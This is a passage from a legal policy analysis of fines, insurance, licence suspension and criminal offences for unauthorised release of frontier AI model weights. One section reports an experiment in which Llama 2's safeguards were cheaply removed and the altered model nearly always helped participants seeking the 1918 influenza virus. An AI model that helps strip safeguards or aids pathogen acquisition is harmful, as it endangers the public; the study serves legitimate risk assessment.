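The deterrence formula fails when the necessary fine is more than the offender owns. Suppose the employee in Case B has $400,000 in savings and someone offers him $100,000 for the weights. If he thinks he has a 20% chance of being caught, the fine would have to exceed $500,000. He can lose only $400,000, so his expected loss is $80,000, and raising the fine to $50 million would make no difference. An employee who leaks a model because he believes everyone should have it may not be considering money. Neither employee would face a fine under SB 53 or the RAISE Act, because their penalties apply only to developers.

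Companies can also be unable to pay. A start-up with $50 million in the bank might publish a model, receive a much larger fine and go bankrupt. Even a large developer could not pay for the damage from a pandemic.

Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023), in *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access*, proposed compulsory insurance for this reason. They compared AI developers to the owners of nuclear power plants, who are liable for the damage their plants cause even when they are not at fault. Under their scheme, a developer would be liable for foreseeable damage above a catastrophic threshold if its released weights contributed to it, even if somebody else removed the safeguards and carried out the attack. The scheme would cover deliberate and accidental releases, leaks by insiders and thefts by outsiders.

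Their proposal grew out of an experiment at MIT. Seventeen participants posed as attackers trying to obtain the 1918 pandemic influenza virus, using the original Llama 2 and a version with its safeguards removed. The original usually refused openly malicious requests, while the altered version nearly always tried to help. No participant obtained all the necessary information in the one to three hours available, though one came very close. Removing the safeguards cost about $200, whereas Meta spent roughly $5 million on computing power to train the model.

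The experiment is good evidence that stripping safeguards is cheap, but weaker evidence that the model made an attack easier, because no comparison group worked with a search engine alone. The case for insurance does not depend on that second result, because an insurer should charge little to cover a model that adds little danger.

Insurance would put a price on a release before the developer publishes it. If an insurer thought a release had a 0.5% chance of contributing to a $10 billion catastrophe, it would need to charge at least $50 million. Gopal and colleagues expected developers to hire good outside evaluators, because insurers would charge more for models they knew less about. Under their scheme, a model with no feasible path to catastrophe would cost nothing to insure.

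A company that publishes without a licence would probably not buy insurance either, so the regulator should require insurance as a condition of the development licence. The policy would then already be in force when a leak or theft happens. In Case B, the insurer would pay victims whom the employee could not compensate. The insurer would also have a reason to inspect the developer's security every year. This would not punish a careful employer for its employee's crime, because the payment compensates victims and is due even if the company did nothing wrong. But the policy must not cover fines, or they would no longer deter the company.

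The proposal leaves some hard problems unsolved. An attacker may have used several models, and investigators may never find out which one helped. Copies also last indefinitely, so an insurer cannot cover just one year and then withdraw. Insurers have no record of AI catastrophes on which to base a premium, and they might refuse to cover the largest losses at any price. Gopal and colleagues allow for a cap on liability, as nuclear law has in the United States. A cap would make insurance easier to find but leave the public to bear the worst losses.

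### The right to a jury

American law limits how an agency can impose a fine. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the Securities and Exchange Commission could not impose civil penalties for securities fraud in in-house proceedings. The Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) explains the Court's reasoning. The Seventh Amendment preserves the right to a jury in "suits at common law", and a penalty that punishes is the kind of remedy common-law courts traditionally gave. Securities fraud also closely resembled the common-law action for fraud.

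The Court recognises an exception for "public rights", which covers matters such as immigration and patents. An AI regulator might claim this exception, because publishing a model without a licence has no obvious equivalent in the common law. Basing a whole system of fines on it would be risky, because in *Jarkesy* the Court treated the remedy as the most important factor and warned against applying the exception so broadly that it displaces the rule.

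The Supreme Court described a safer design on 4 June 2026, in *FCC v. AT&T*. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had fined four phone companies for how they handled customers' location data. The fines included about $80 million for T-Mobile and $57 million for AT&T. AT&T persuaded one appeals court that the procedure violated its right to a jury, while two others upheld the fines against its competitors. The Supreme Court sided with the FCC, eight to one.

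The Supreme Court upheld the FCC's orders because they have almost no legal force. A company can refuse to pay, and the government can then collect only by suing and proving its case from scratch to a jury. According to Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Upholds FCC's Authority to Issue Non-Final Forfeiture Orders* (2026), the decision depends entirely on that limited effect. Justice Thomas accepted the jury analysis but dissented because AT&T and Verizon had paid believing in good faith that they had to. An AI regulator should tell companies plainly that they may refuse to pay and wait for a trial.

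The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could copy this design. Until a court rules, the law should impose no penalty for refusing to pay, charge no interest and forbid the agency to use the unpaid fine against the company in other proceedings. A licensing authority could then not suspend a licence merely because the company had an unpaid fine, but it could probably still suspend it because of the release itself, if it proved the facts separately.

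Delay would make the fine less of a deterrent. News reports revealed the abuses of location data in 2018, but the FCC didn't issue its fines until 2024. If the company in Case A paid $333 million six years after the release and earned 5% a year on the money in the meantime, the fine would be worth about $249 million on the day it published. To deter as much as a $333 million fine paid that day, the later fine would have to be about $447 million. Congress could tell the trial court to add interest from the date of the release when it enters judgment. This would probably not conflict with the ban on interest before judgment.

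Having to go to court also reduces the chance of punishment. Under the FCC's system, the Justice Department has to bring the case, and it may have other priorities. If the company expected the department to sue 70% of the time and win 90% of those cases, the chance of punishment would be 63%, and the fine would have to exceed $476 million. Congress could give the AI regulator its own power to sue, as the Congressional Research Service suggests for agencies generally. That makes sense here because other parts of the government may be the developer's customers.

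The FRONTIER Act avoids most of this problem by having the Attorney General, or a participating state attorney general, sue for the fines. Romney introduced S. 5616 six months after *Jarkesy*, but his bill was more vulnerable because a Commerce Department official would have issued the fines. *Jarkesy* does not affect New York's $1,000 daily fine, since the Seventh Amendment does not bind the states. A jury would not necessarily have to apply the deterrence formula. In *Tull v. United States* (1987), the Supreme Court held that a jury must decide whether the defendant is liable for a civil penalty, but that a judge may set the amount.

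### Excessive fines

The Eighth Amendment forbids "excessive fines". In *United States v. Bajakajian* (1998), the government tried to keep $357,144 that a traveller had failed to declare when leaving the country. He had come by the money lawfully, and the maximum fine under the sentencing guidelines was $5,000. The Supreme Court held that a punitive forfeiture is unconstitutional if it is grossly disproportionate to the gravity of the offence, and that this one was. In *Timbs v. Indiana* (2019), the Court held that the ban on excessive fines also applies to the states.

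The Supreme Court has not settled whether the Excessive Fines Clause protects companies, but a legislature should assume that it does. The Colorado Supreme Court held in 2019 that a company could rely on it, in a case about daily fines for failing to carry workers' compensation insurance. It also held that courts should compare each day's fine with that day's offence, not judge the total alone. That approach would help a regulator whose daily fines had accumulated because a company refused to obey a takedown order.

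A fine of $333 million in Case A would have a good chance of being upheld, because it is only slightly larger than the gain from a deliberate breach. The company would probably reply that its model had hurt nobody by the time of the trial. That argument has some force, since the Court in *Bajakajian* stressed how little harm the traveller had done. The government's best answer would be to cite the test results that put the model on the register and the model's lead over lawful rivals on the day of release. A fine of $12 billion for a conglomerate whose model barely crossed the threshold would be much harder to defend.

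The Court has also left open whether judges must consider what an offender can afford. If they must, they might have to reduce the fine in Case B, which the employee could never have paid.

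## Suspending or revoking a licence

Suspending or revoking a company's licence can stop it from training another model, whereas a fine leaves it free to do so, even if the fine takes away everything the company gained by publishing the last one. A legislature would have to draw the procedure from general administrative law and from the rules for industries that already need permission to do dangerous work. A fair procedure gives the company notice and a chance to correct the problem, allows an interim suspension in urgent cases, and then provides a hearing, a decision, an appeal and a way to regain the licence.

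### The default rule and its exceptions

Before a US federal agency starts proceedings to suspend or revoke a licence, the Administrative Procedure Act (5 U.S.C. 558(c)) requires it to tell the holder in writing which facts may justify the action, and to give the holder an opportunity to "demonstrate or achieve compliance". The Act's definition of a licence includes permits, registrations and charters. The rule would also apply to licences under a new AI law unless Congress wrote a different one.

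The holder gets no such second chance if the breach was wilful, or if "public health, interest, or safety requires otherwise". A deliberate release meets the first exception. Poor security is harder to classify because courts disagree about what wilful means. In *Goodman v. Benson* (1961), one federal appeals court counted careless disregard of the law's requirements as wilful. Another, in *Capitol Packing v. United States* (1965), required an intentional misdeed or gross neglect of a known duty. A release law should define the term.

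Section 558(c) does not guarantee a full hearing with witnesses, so the licensing statute has to require one by calling for a decision "on the record" after a hearing. The statute should also set the security standards or order the regulator to set them early, because a regulator that waited for its first leak before writing the rules would have no standard to enforce. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) describes how slowly agencies make rules. White House review of a proposed rule can take 90 days, public comment another 30 to 60, and review of the final rule 90 more. If both reviews run to the limit, the process takes at least seven months, plus the time the agency needs to answer the comments.

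### What due process adds

The Constitution sets a minimum level of procedural protection that Congress cannot lower. In *Bell v. Burson* (1971), the Supreme Court held that a state could not take away a driving licence without due process. Courts decide how much process is due using the test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). They weigh what the holder stands to lose, the risk of a mistake and how far extra safeguards would reduce it, and the government's interest, including the cost of those safeguards.

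A 60-day suspension of all sales would cost the company in Case A, which takes in about $27 million a day, $1.6 billion in revenue. That is nearly five times the $333 million fine, so an interim suspension would be a heavier punishment than the fine, imposed before anyone had proved a violation. The regulator can reduce the damage by suspending only training and new launches. But if a halted training run still cost $5 million a day, 60 days would cost $300 million, which equals the company's entire expected gain.

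The government may suspend a licence before a hearing if it holds one promptly afterwards. In *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), New York had suspended a racehorse trainer after his horse failed a drug test. The Supreme Court accepted the immediate suspension but found the procedure unconstitutional because it did not assure him of a prompt hearing. In *FDIC v. Mallen* (1988), the Court accepted a wait of up to 90 days for a bank officer suspended after his indictment. Limiting an AI company's wait to 60 days would probably be constitutional.

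Secret evidence is a further problem, because the tests that identify a dangerous model may be classified. In *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), the president had ordered a Chinese-owned company to sell wind farms near a navy site. An appeals court held that the company should have seen the unclassified evidence and had a chance to rebut it. An AI developer should get at least the same protection. Congress could also let lawyers with security clearances see the classified evidence.

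Mark and Scher call the due-process concerns about approving AI models negligible, though they want the law to define what a developer is entitled to and when that entitlement begins. Their view seems right for a company whose first application fails, but a company that has hired staff and borrowed money because it already held a licence has a much stronger due-process claim.

The right to a jury is probably a smaller obstacle to revoking a licence than to imposing a fine. In *Helvering v. Mitchell* (1938), the Supreme Court treated revoking a voluntarily granted privilege as typically not punitive. The argument is weaker if the regulator says it is revoking the licence as a punishment, so it should base its decision on whether the company can be trusted with the next model.

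### How reactors and airlines lose permission

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can order a licence holder to stop work at once. Before the overhaul of the Commission's regulations that President Trump ordered in May 2025, such an order had to state the violations and the reasons for urgency (10 CFR 2.202). The holder normally had 20 days to answer and demand a hearing. It could also ask for the immediate effect to be lifted by arguing that the order rested on "mere suspicion, unfounded allegations, or error".

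On 31 March 1987, the commission shut down the Peach Bottom nuclear plant in Pennsylvania after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty. The plant did not restart until 1989, after the company had replaced managers and retrained staff. This is a useful precedent for Case C because the commission acted on bad habits before they caused an accident.

Congress set tighter deadlines for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in 49 U.S.C. 44709. Normally, a pilot or airline that appeals can keep flying until the appeal ends, but if the FAA declares an emergency, its order takes effect immediately. The pilot or airline then has 48 hours to challenge the emergency declaration at the National Transportation Safety Board, a separate agency, which must rule within five days. The board must decide the whole appeal within 60 days of the FAA's declaration, and a federal court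 can review the result.

The table sets both systems beside a possible procedure for AI licences.

| Step | Nuclear commission | FAA in an emergency | Possible AI procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice and chance to correct | Not needed for wilful breaches or urgent danger | The FAA states its charges but need not wait for an answer | 7 days for a security weakness, 30 for a paperwork failure, none for a deliberate release |
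| Interim suspension | Immediate, with reasons | Immediate | Immediate, limited to training and new launches unless the existing service is dangerous |
| Challenge to the urgency | With the answer, normally due in 20 days, or sooner | Within 48 hours; ruling within 5 days | Same as the FAA |
| Hearing and decision | Prompt, but no fixed deadline | Within 60 days | Within 60 days, or the suspension lapses unless the company caused the delay |
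| Appeal to a court | Yes | Yes | Yes; a revocation stays in force unless the court pauses it |
| Getting the licence back | Meet the conditions in the order | Apply again; a pilot normally waits a year | After suspension, pass an outside security test; after revocation, wait a year and apply again under new management |

The FAA's deadlines and separate appeal board would work well for AI licences. The nuclear commission's hearing panels usually include scientists or engineers as well as a lawyer. That mix would also help in AI cases, since a judge may not know whether a company's access controls are adequate.

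The physical side of both systems would work poorly for AI. Grounding an aircraft prevents it from crashing, but revoking a developer's licence doesn't affect weights that strangers have already downloaded. A regulator can also see whether an airline is flying, whereas an unlicensed company might rent chips under another name. Smith's idea of licensing data centres would help prevent this if operators had to check a customer's development licence before starting a large training run.

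### After the licence has gone

If a company needs a licence to hold a frontier model, losing that licence makes it illegal for the company to keep the weights, so the law must specify who takes them. The Atomic Energy Act lets the Nuclear Regulatory Commission retake special nuclear material, such as plutonium, as soon as it revokes a licence. An AI regulator could also collect the weights, but it could never be sure that it had every copy.

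Handing the weights to the government would also give officials a reason to revoke a licence, because a defence ministry might like to own a model it currently has to rent. It would be better for an independent custodian to hold one encrypted copy, with no right to run it, while inspectors supervise the deletion of all other copies. The company could then sell its rights to another licence holder if the regulator approved the buyer.

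A company that is closing down is a bad place to keep weights, because its security staff may leave first and unpaid engineers have less reason to be loyal. The statute should require the company to keep paying for security until the custodian has the weights. The duties to report incidents, preserve logs and carry insurance should also continue after the licence is revoked. If they were only licence conditions, they would end with the licence, when the regulator most needs them.

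How revocation affects the company's other models depends on how many licences the company has. If a single licence covers the whole process, an option Smith also considers, revoking it would stop all the company's licensed work at once. Mark and Scher explain that aviation regulators approve a design separately from its manufacture. An AI law could likewise separate permission for each model from the company's general licence to develop. The regulator could then withdraw a faulty model without closing a sound company, or stop an untrustworthy company from training while its older, safer models stay in service.

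Customers need time to move to another service. A hospital that has built its records system on a model, for example, cannot replace it quickly. If the service is safe to run, the regulator could let existing customers keep using it for 90 days and forbid the company from taking new ones. Another licensed company might have to run the service in the meantime, because managers who have lost their licence have little reason to run it carefully.

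After a revocation, the owners may start again under another name. Under 14 CFR 119.39, the FAA may refuse a new airline's application if a person with control or a substantial ownership interest had a similar role at an airline that lost its certificate and materially contributed to the loss. The same applies to key managers. An AI law should copy this test and extend it to buyers of the old company's weights and training data. Ordinary engineers should be free to join other companies, because banning hundreds of people who had no part in the decision would be unfair and would push some of them abroad.

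### The "corporate death penalty"

A US bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, goes much further than revocation. Introduced by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar on 23 September 2026, it would permanently ban systems that exceed human abilities across most tasks, or that could plan and carry out humanity's disempowerment. It would also pause work on other advanced models until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had set rules. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that the pause would cover systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, and that companies building or selling them afterwards would need a charter from the department. The bill is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, according to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Los Angeles Times, 2026).

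*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary by Sanders and Casar, states that entities violating the bill's pauses and prohibitions "shall be subject to the corporate death penalty" and that individuals would face prison terms. It does not define "corporate death penalty", and press accounts differ. The trade publication MeriTalk explains it as forcing a company to dissolve, cancel its charter and permanently stop doing business. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* reports that companies could lose their authorisation to operate, and that intellectual property and assets associated with violations could be forfeited.

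A company that lost its charter from the new department could still sell advertising or cloud storage, whereas a dissolved company could do neither. In America, states normally create corporations, and Delaware, where both OpenAI and Anthropic are incorporated, already lets its attorney general ask a court to revoke the corporate charter of a company that abuses its powers. A federal power to dissolve companies would be more unusual, and would need a procedure at least as careful as the one for removing a licence.

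Dissolution adds little protection once the company can no longer train models. It could make things worse, because a dissolved company sells its property to pay creditors and shareholders, and the weights may be its most valuable asset. A large corporate group could also limit the damage to itself by putting its AI work in a subsidiary, so that only the subsidiary would be dissolved.

Forfeiture deals with the sale problem by taking the assets away, but its severity as a punishment varies oddly. The model in Case A cost $500 million to train but is worth much less to its owner after strangers have downloaded it. If a court counted the data centre as associated with the violation, however, the company could lose billions. The ban on excessive fines would apply to a punitive forfeiture, as in *Bajakajian*, so a court might refuse to go that far. A sensible law would limit forfeiture to the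 weights, the unpublished training software and the profits from the release.

Sanders and Casar also want the new agency to supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. If nobody is allowed to have a system, destroying it removes the question of who should keep it, but destruction is a poor rule for an ordinary restricted model, which may be safe to run behind proper controls.

### What Arthur Andersen can and cannot prove

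Opponents of severe corporate penalties usually cite Arthur Andersen, once one of the world's five largest accounting firms, with about 28,000 employees in the United States. It had audited the energy company Enron and destroyed documents as an investigation approached. A federal jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice in June 2002. The Securities and Exchange Commission's rules barred convicted felons from practising before it, so Andersen agreed to stop auditing public companies by the end of August. The Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction in 2005 because of faulty jury instructions, but by then almost nothing was left of the firm.

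Andersen's collapse had causes besides the conviction. Clients were leaving over the Enron scandal before the trial began, and Andersen had already settled with regulators over its audits of Waste Management. Later evidence suggests the case was unusual. In *Arthur Andersen and the Myth of the Corporate Death Penalty*, Gabriel Markoff (2013) traced the publicly traded companies convicted in the United States between 2001 and 2010 and found none that had failed because of its conviction.

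That is good evidence that a conviction doesn't usually destroy a company, but weaker evidence about losing a licence. Prosecutors may have offered settlements to the most fragile companies, so the convicted ones were perhaps the most likely to survive. Many of them could also continue their main business after conviction, which Andersen could not. A company that only develops frontier models would be in Andersen's position if its licence were revoked.

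Andersen's collapse harmed the firm more than the supply of audits. Other firms hired many of its partners and took over its clients, but the "Big Five" became the "Big Four". AI could become more concentrated in the same way, because only a few companies work at the frontier and losing one would strengthen the rest. Andersen's conviction was reversed three years later, too late to help a firm that had closed in the first summer. This is the best argument for the FAA's 60-day limit and for suspending a licence before revoking it.

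### A company too important to close

A threat to revoke a licence is hard to believe if the company's models run hospitals or military systems. Under the Atomic Energy Act, when the public needs a plant to keep running after its owner has lost the licence, the commission can take possession of the plant and have it operated, with fair payment to the owner. An AI law could similarly let the regulator appoint another licensed company to run essential services.

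A milder penalty is to limit the company's growth. When TD Bank pleaded guilty in October 2024 to failures in its controls against money laundering, it kept its charter, but its US regulator barred its two US banks from growing beyond about $434 billion in assets. An AI regulator could likewise cap the computing power a company may use for training. Existing customers would notice little, but the company would gradually fall behind its rivals. The regulator could raise the cap as the company repaired its controls.

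### Cases A and C, and people without a licence

In Case A the company published a restricted model on purpose, so section 558(c) does not entitle it to a chance to correct the violation first. The regulator should suspend its permission to train and launch models on the same day. The hearing could be short, because the company published under its own name and the main dispute would be over what it did afterwards. A six-month suspension would be severe, since open models trail the frontier by only four months. Concealment or an earlier release would still justify revocation.

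A suspension also adds to the financial burden of a fine. If deterrence requires a penalty of about $300 million and the suspension costs the company the same amount, a court that ignored that cost when setting the fine would take roughly twice what deterrence requires. The judge should base any reduction in the fine on the company's actual loss, which may be small if it had no training run planned.

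In Case C, an inspector who finds the weak access controls before the theft gives the company written notice and seven days to repair them. If the company ignores two such notices, its neglect should count as wilful under either court's definition, and the regulator can suspend the licence without another warning. After a theft, danger to the public would justify suspending the licence immediately, even if the company had only been careless. Permanent revocation should be rare in such cases, because otherwise companies would stop reporting thefts.

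Suspending or revoking licences cannot penalise those who never had one, such as the employee in Case B, the thief in Case C, an anonymous stranger who reposts the file, or a foreign developer that never applied for an American licence. The regulator could at most forbid licensed companies to give the employee access to weights again. A company may even avoid these penalties by training a model in secret and publishing it without applying for a licence. The law must therefore make unlicensed development and release offences in themselves, so that developers that follow the licensing rules are not the only ones who risk a penalty.

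## Criminal charges against those who release model code

American prosecutors could already charge the employee in Case B and the thief in Case C, neither of whom holds a licence that could be revoked. Prosecutors could not charge the managers in Case A merely for publishing the company's own model, because no federal law makes that a crime.

### What prosecutors can charge today

In *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024) surveyed 15 powers that the US government might use to track and license advanced AI without a new statute. They deliberately included some unlikely ones, but their short answer to whether existing powers could support a full licensing system was still "no". Several of the laws they surveyed carry prison terms, but Congress wrote none of them with model weights in mind.

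The obvious charge against an insider is theft of trade secrets, under 18 U.S.C. 1832. The government must prove that the insider took the secret for the economic benefit of someone other than its owner, and intended or knew that this would injure the owner. The maximum sentence is 10 years in prison. If the defendant intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government or its agents, the crime is economic espionage, which has a maximum sentence of 15 years.

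The best-known AI case under these laws is the prosecution of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer. Starting in May 2022, he copied confidential material into a notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDF files and uploaded them to a personal account. The files described Google's AI chips and the software that runs its AI data centres. During this period, Ding was also working with two Chinese technology companies. In January 2026, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft.

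The verdict shows that prosecutors can win such a case, but it came more than three and a half years after the first upload. Ding also kept the material for business purposes rather than publishing it. Section 1832 is harder to apply to an employee who posts weights because he thinks everyone should have them. Prosecutors would argue that he meant to benefit every company that might use the free model. He could reply that he wanted to benefit science or the public and had not thought about money.

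Old property laws can also fail to cover software. Sergey Aleynikov, a programmer at Goldman Sachs, uploaded part of the bank's trading code before leaving for a competitor, and a court sentenced him to 97 months in prison. In 2012 an appeals court overturned his convictions, holding that code sent over the internet was not "goods" under the law against transporting stolen property, and that the trade-secret law of the time did not cover a program the bank never meant to sell. Congress closed the second gap that year by extending the trade-secret law to products and services *used* in commerce, which should include a model that a company runs privately for paying customers.

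The thief in Case C has probably also committed a computer crime by breaking into the developer's network. The employee in Case B may not have committed one. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a police officer who searched a database in exchange for a bribe had not exceeded his authorised access, because he was allowed to use the database. An engineer with permission to open the weights could make the same argument.

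| Existing federal offence | What the accused must have intended or known | Longest prison term | Why it does not cover Case A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of trade secrets | That somebody else would benefit economically and the owner would suffer | 10 years | The company owns the secret |
| Economic espionage | That a foreign government or its agent would benefit | 15 years | The company owns the secret |
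| Computer intrusion to take valuable information | That he was entering a system, or part of one, without permission | 5 years for a first offence | The company may use its own computers |
| Export-control violation | That the export was unlawful | 20 years | The controls generally exclude what is published to everyone |

Export law still matters if someone sends weights privately to a foreign buyer. Its specific entry for weights no longer exists, but restrictions on embargoed countries and foreign military users can still apply.

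Bullock and colleagues also thought the government unlikely to use the statutes on biological and chemical weapons for licensing. Both require the accused to act knowingly. A company that publishes a general-purpose model may know that someone could misuse it without knowingly helping a particular person to make a weapon.

### The elements of a release offence

A new offence could apply to anyone who, without permission, publishes the weights of a registered model or gives them to a person the licence does not cover. The same would apply to any software listed in the model's register entry. The prosecution would have to prove each element beyond reasonable doubt.

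Prosecutors should usually find it easy to prove that the code was released and that it belonged to a registered model. Server logs can show the upload, and a certified copy of the register can show that the model was on it that day. A digital fingerprint or an expert's comparison can connect the uploaded file to the register entry. If the law also forbids publishing a model that is waiting for its test results, the prosecution would have to prove that the developer had submitted it for testing.

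A conviction should require that the accused knew both what the file was and that the model was restricted. Suppose an engineer uploads a folder that he believes holds last year's unrestricted model, but a colleague has put the weights of a new, restricted model in it. The engineer knows he is publishing a model but doesn't know it is restricted, so he should not go to prison. The regulator can prevent many such mistakes, and many false claims of ignorance, by requiring developers to label restricted files and tell everyone with access that the files are restricted.

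Under *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a Supreme Court patent case that drew on criminal law, wilful blindness counts as knowledge when a person believes there is a high probability that a fact exists and takes deliberate steps to avoid learning of it. An executive who suspects that a model is on the register and tells his staff not to check would meet that test.

A law against releasing model code should specify the mental state that prosecutors must prove about the lack of permission. In *Ruan v. United States* (2022), a case about doctors who prescribed opioids, the Supreme Court applied the word "knowingly" to the lack of authorisation, although the statute did not expressly connect the two. A court might read a release law the same way. If Congress wants the law to cover a manager who ignored clear signs that a permission had expired, it should state that recklessness about permission is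 enough.

The statute also has to cover attempts explicitly, because the United States has no general federal law against attempting a crime. Uploading a frontier model can take more than a day, so a developer might catch an employee halfway through. By then the employee would have taken a "substantial step" towards the crime, which is the usual test for an attempt. Someone who voluntarily stops before anyone has received the weights should have a defence.

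A general law already covers conspiracy, with a maximum sentence of five years in prison. The prosecution must prove an agreement to commit the crime and, under that law, some act to further it. Two employees who agree to copy a particular restricted model and rent a server for it meet both requirements, while people who argue online that all weights should be free have not agreed to commit a crime.

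The accused should also be able to rely on a written statement from the regulator that the release was allowed, even if the regulator was wrong. The defence that a rival had already lawfully published an equal model should apply in criminal cases as it does in civil ones. If thieves forced someone to hand over a password, that person could rely on the ordinary defence of duress.

### How the mental state changes the result

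In *Bryan v. United States* (1998), the Supreme Court explained that "wilful" in criminal cases generally means the accused knew his conduct was unlawful, though not necessarily which law it broke. A person acts knowingly if he is aware of the relevant facts. He is reckless if he consciously ignores a substantial and unjustifiable risk, and negligent if he fails to notice a risk a reasonable person would have noticed.

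The table adds some people to the three cases and shows whether each person would be guilty if the law required at least the mental state at the top of the column.

| Person | Wilful | Knowing | Reckless | Negligent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case A: manager who knew the release was illegal | Guilty | Guilty | Guilty | Guilty |
| Case A: manager whose lawyer wrongly said an old permission covered the model | Not guilty | Depends on whether he must know that permission was missing | Guilty only if he ignored signs that the advice was wrong | Guilty if a careful manager would have checked |
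| Case B: employee who posted the weights on purpose | Guilty | Guilty | Guilty | Guilty |
| Case B, changed: employee who ignored a warning that a shared folder might be public | Not guilty | Not guilty | Guilty | Guilty |
| Case C: thief who posted the weights | Guilty | Guilty | Guilty | Guilty |
| Case C: security chief who ignored two warnings | Not guilty | Not guilty | Guilty | Guilty |
| Case C: engineer who overlooked a configuration error | Not guilty | Not guilty | Not guilty | Guilty if a reasonable engineer would have seen it |

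People who release model code deliberately are the most blameworthy, and they are guilty whichever mental state the offense requires. Lowering that requirement therefore mainly extends liability to security staff and managers who made mistakes.

The main offence should therefore require that the defendant knew the code was being published and knew that publication was restricted. A separate offence with a much shorter sentence, perhaps two years at most, could cover recklessness by people whose job is to protect the weights or approve releases. The security chief in Case C would be the typical defendant. Negligence is better handled through fines and licence conditions, since the engineer who overlooked an error is also the person most likely to report it.

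### Why courts resist prison without a guilty mind

American courts often read a knowledge requirement into a criminal statute even where Congress left one out or wrote it ambiguously. In *Liparota v. United States* (1985), a restaurant owner bought food stamps from an undercover agent for less than their face value. The Supreme Court held that the government had to prove he knew the purchase was unauthorised. Otherwise, the law could have made criminals of people who unknowingly broke a technical rule.

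The defendant in *Staples v. United States* (1994) had a rifle that could fire automatically, which made it a machine gun that he had to register. He said it had never fired that way for him. The statute did not mention knowledge, but the Court required proof that he knew the rifle could fire automatically, partly because it thought the possible 10-year sentence was too harsh for someone who might not have known the facts.

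A dangerous capability in a model can go unnoticed, a bit like the rifle's automatic fire. A person can use a model for months without learning that it can design a pathogen. If a law imposed 10 or 20 years in prison for publishing a model with a forbidden capability, regardless of what the publisher knew, that could lead a court to require proof that the publisher knew about the capability.

The government could respond by citing *United States v. Freed* (1971), in which the Supreme Court allowed a prosecution for possessing unregistered hand grenades without proof that the accused knew they were unregistered, because nobody should be surprised that the law regulates grenades. Engineers at a frontier company would hardly be surprised that the law regulates their weights, but a student who finds an unlabelled file online might be. Writing the knowledge requirement into the statute is safer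 than leaving judges to decide whether the person who published the model is more like the engineers or the student.

### When executives answer for the company

An executive who orders an unlawful release is guilty under ordinary criminal law, even if a junior engineer carries it out. Since *New York Central v. United States* (1909), federal courts have also held companies criminally responsible for crimes that employees commit within their jobs and at least partly for the company's benefit. This rule covers Case A but would not normally cover Case B, because the employee who leaked the weights was acting against his employer.

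Some executives who neither ordered the release nor knew of it can still be guilty under the responsible-corporate-officer doctrine, because they had the power to prevent a violation and did not use it. The leading case is *United States v. Park* (1975). John Park was president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. Inspectors found signs of rodents in a Baltimore warehouse, warned the company, and found more when they returned. Park had left the problem to subordinates. The Supreme Court upheld his conviction under food law because his position gave him the authority and responsibility to prevent the violation or correct it promptly. An officer who was powerless to do so would have had a defence.

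Park was fined $250. The doctrine mostly concerns misdemeanours, and courts have accepted it partly because the sentences are short. In *United States v. DeCoster* (2016), an appeals court upheld three-month prison sentences for two executives whose company had sold eggs contaminated with salmonella. They had not known about the contamination, but the judges who upheld the sentences pointed to the executives' own failings in running the farms. These cases are weak support for imprisoning an AI executive for ten years over a leak he knew nothing about.

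The doctrine would suit Case C if Congress expressly applied it to security duties and kept the maximum sentence below a year. A chief executive who received an inspector's warning and passed it to a department with no budget would then have a reason to find the money. It would be unfair to prosecute an executive under the doctrine who had paid for proper security and still lost the weights to a foreign intelligence service.

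A stronger method is to make executives certify what they control. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, passed after the Enron scandal, senior officers of public companies certify financial reports. An officer who knowingly certifies a false report faces up to 10 years in prison, or 20 if he does it wilfully. An AI law could require a named officer to certify each year that the company's security meets its licence conditions. If he knew the certificate was false, he would have a guilty mind himself, and prosecutors would not need the doctrine from *Park*.

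British banking law offers another comparison. Since 2016, a senior manager whose decision causes a bank to fail can face up to seven years in prison. The prosecution must prove that the manager knew of the risk and that their conduct fell far below what could reasonably be expected of someone in that position. This standard is close to recklessness. The offence is also tied to a particular decision, which would be useful when a company has many layers of management.

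### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, S. 5493 in the Senate, has the harshest sentences of any current American AI bill. Sanders and Casar say the maximum would be 20 years in prison for people who violate or circumvent its pauses and prohibitions, or attempt to. Tom's Guide reports that the sentences would apply to "certain company decisionmakers and unaffiliated individuals" who act recklessly. Prosecutors would therefore not have to prove that a company's leaders knew they were breaking the law.

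The bill covers far more than machines that outperform humanity. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) explains that the bill would ban anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one of six "precursor" characteristics, defined as traits that "could lead to" superintelligence. These include the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, and the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers.

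Publishing weights appears to fall within these bans, because the prohibition on deployment covers external as well as internal use, according to Reason, and Tom's Guide lists distribution among the acts forbidden for superintelligence. But the published descriptions of the bill do not mention weights. A criminal law should be as explicit as Romney's S. 5616, which expressly defined deployment to include open-source release.

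Under the ban on possession, a company that kept a forbidden model on its own servers would already be breaking the law, and its leaders would risk the maximum sentence of 20 years. Publishing the model would do far more harm but might not raise that maximum. Judges could still give a longer sentence for release within that limit, but the statute should clearly distinguish release from possession. A possession offence could also apply to people who had merely downloaded the file.

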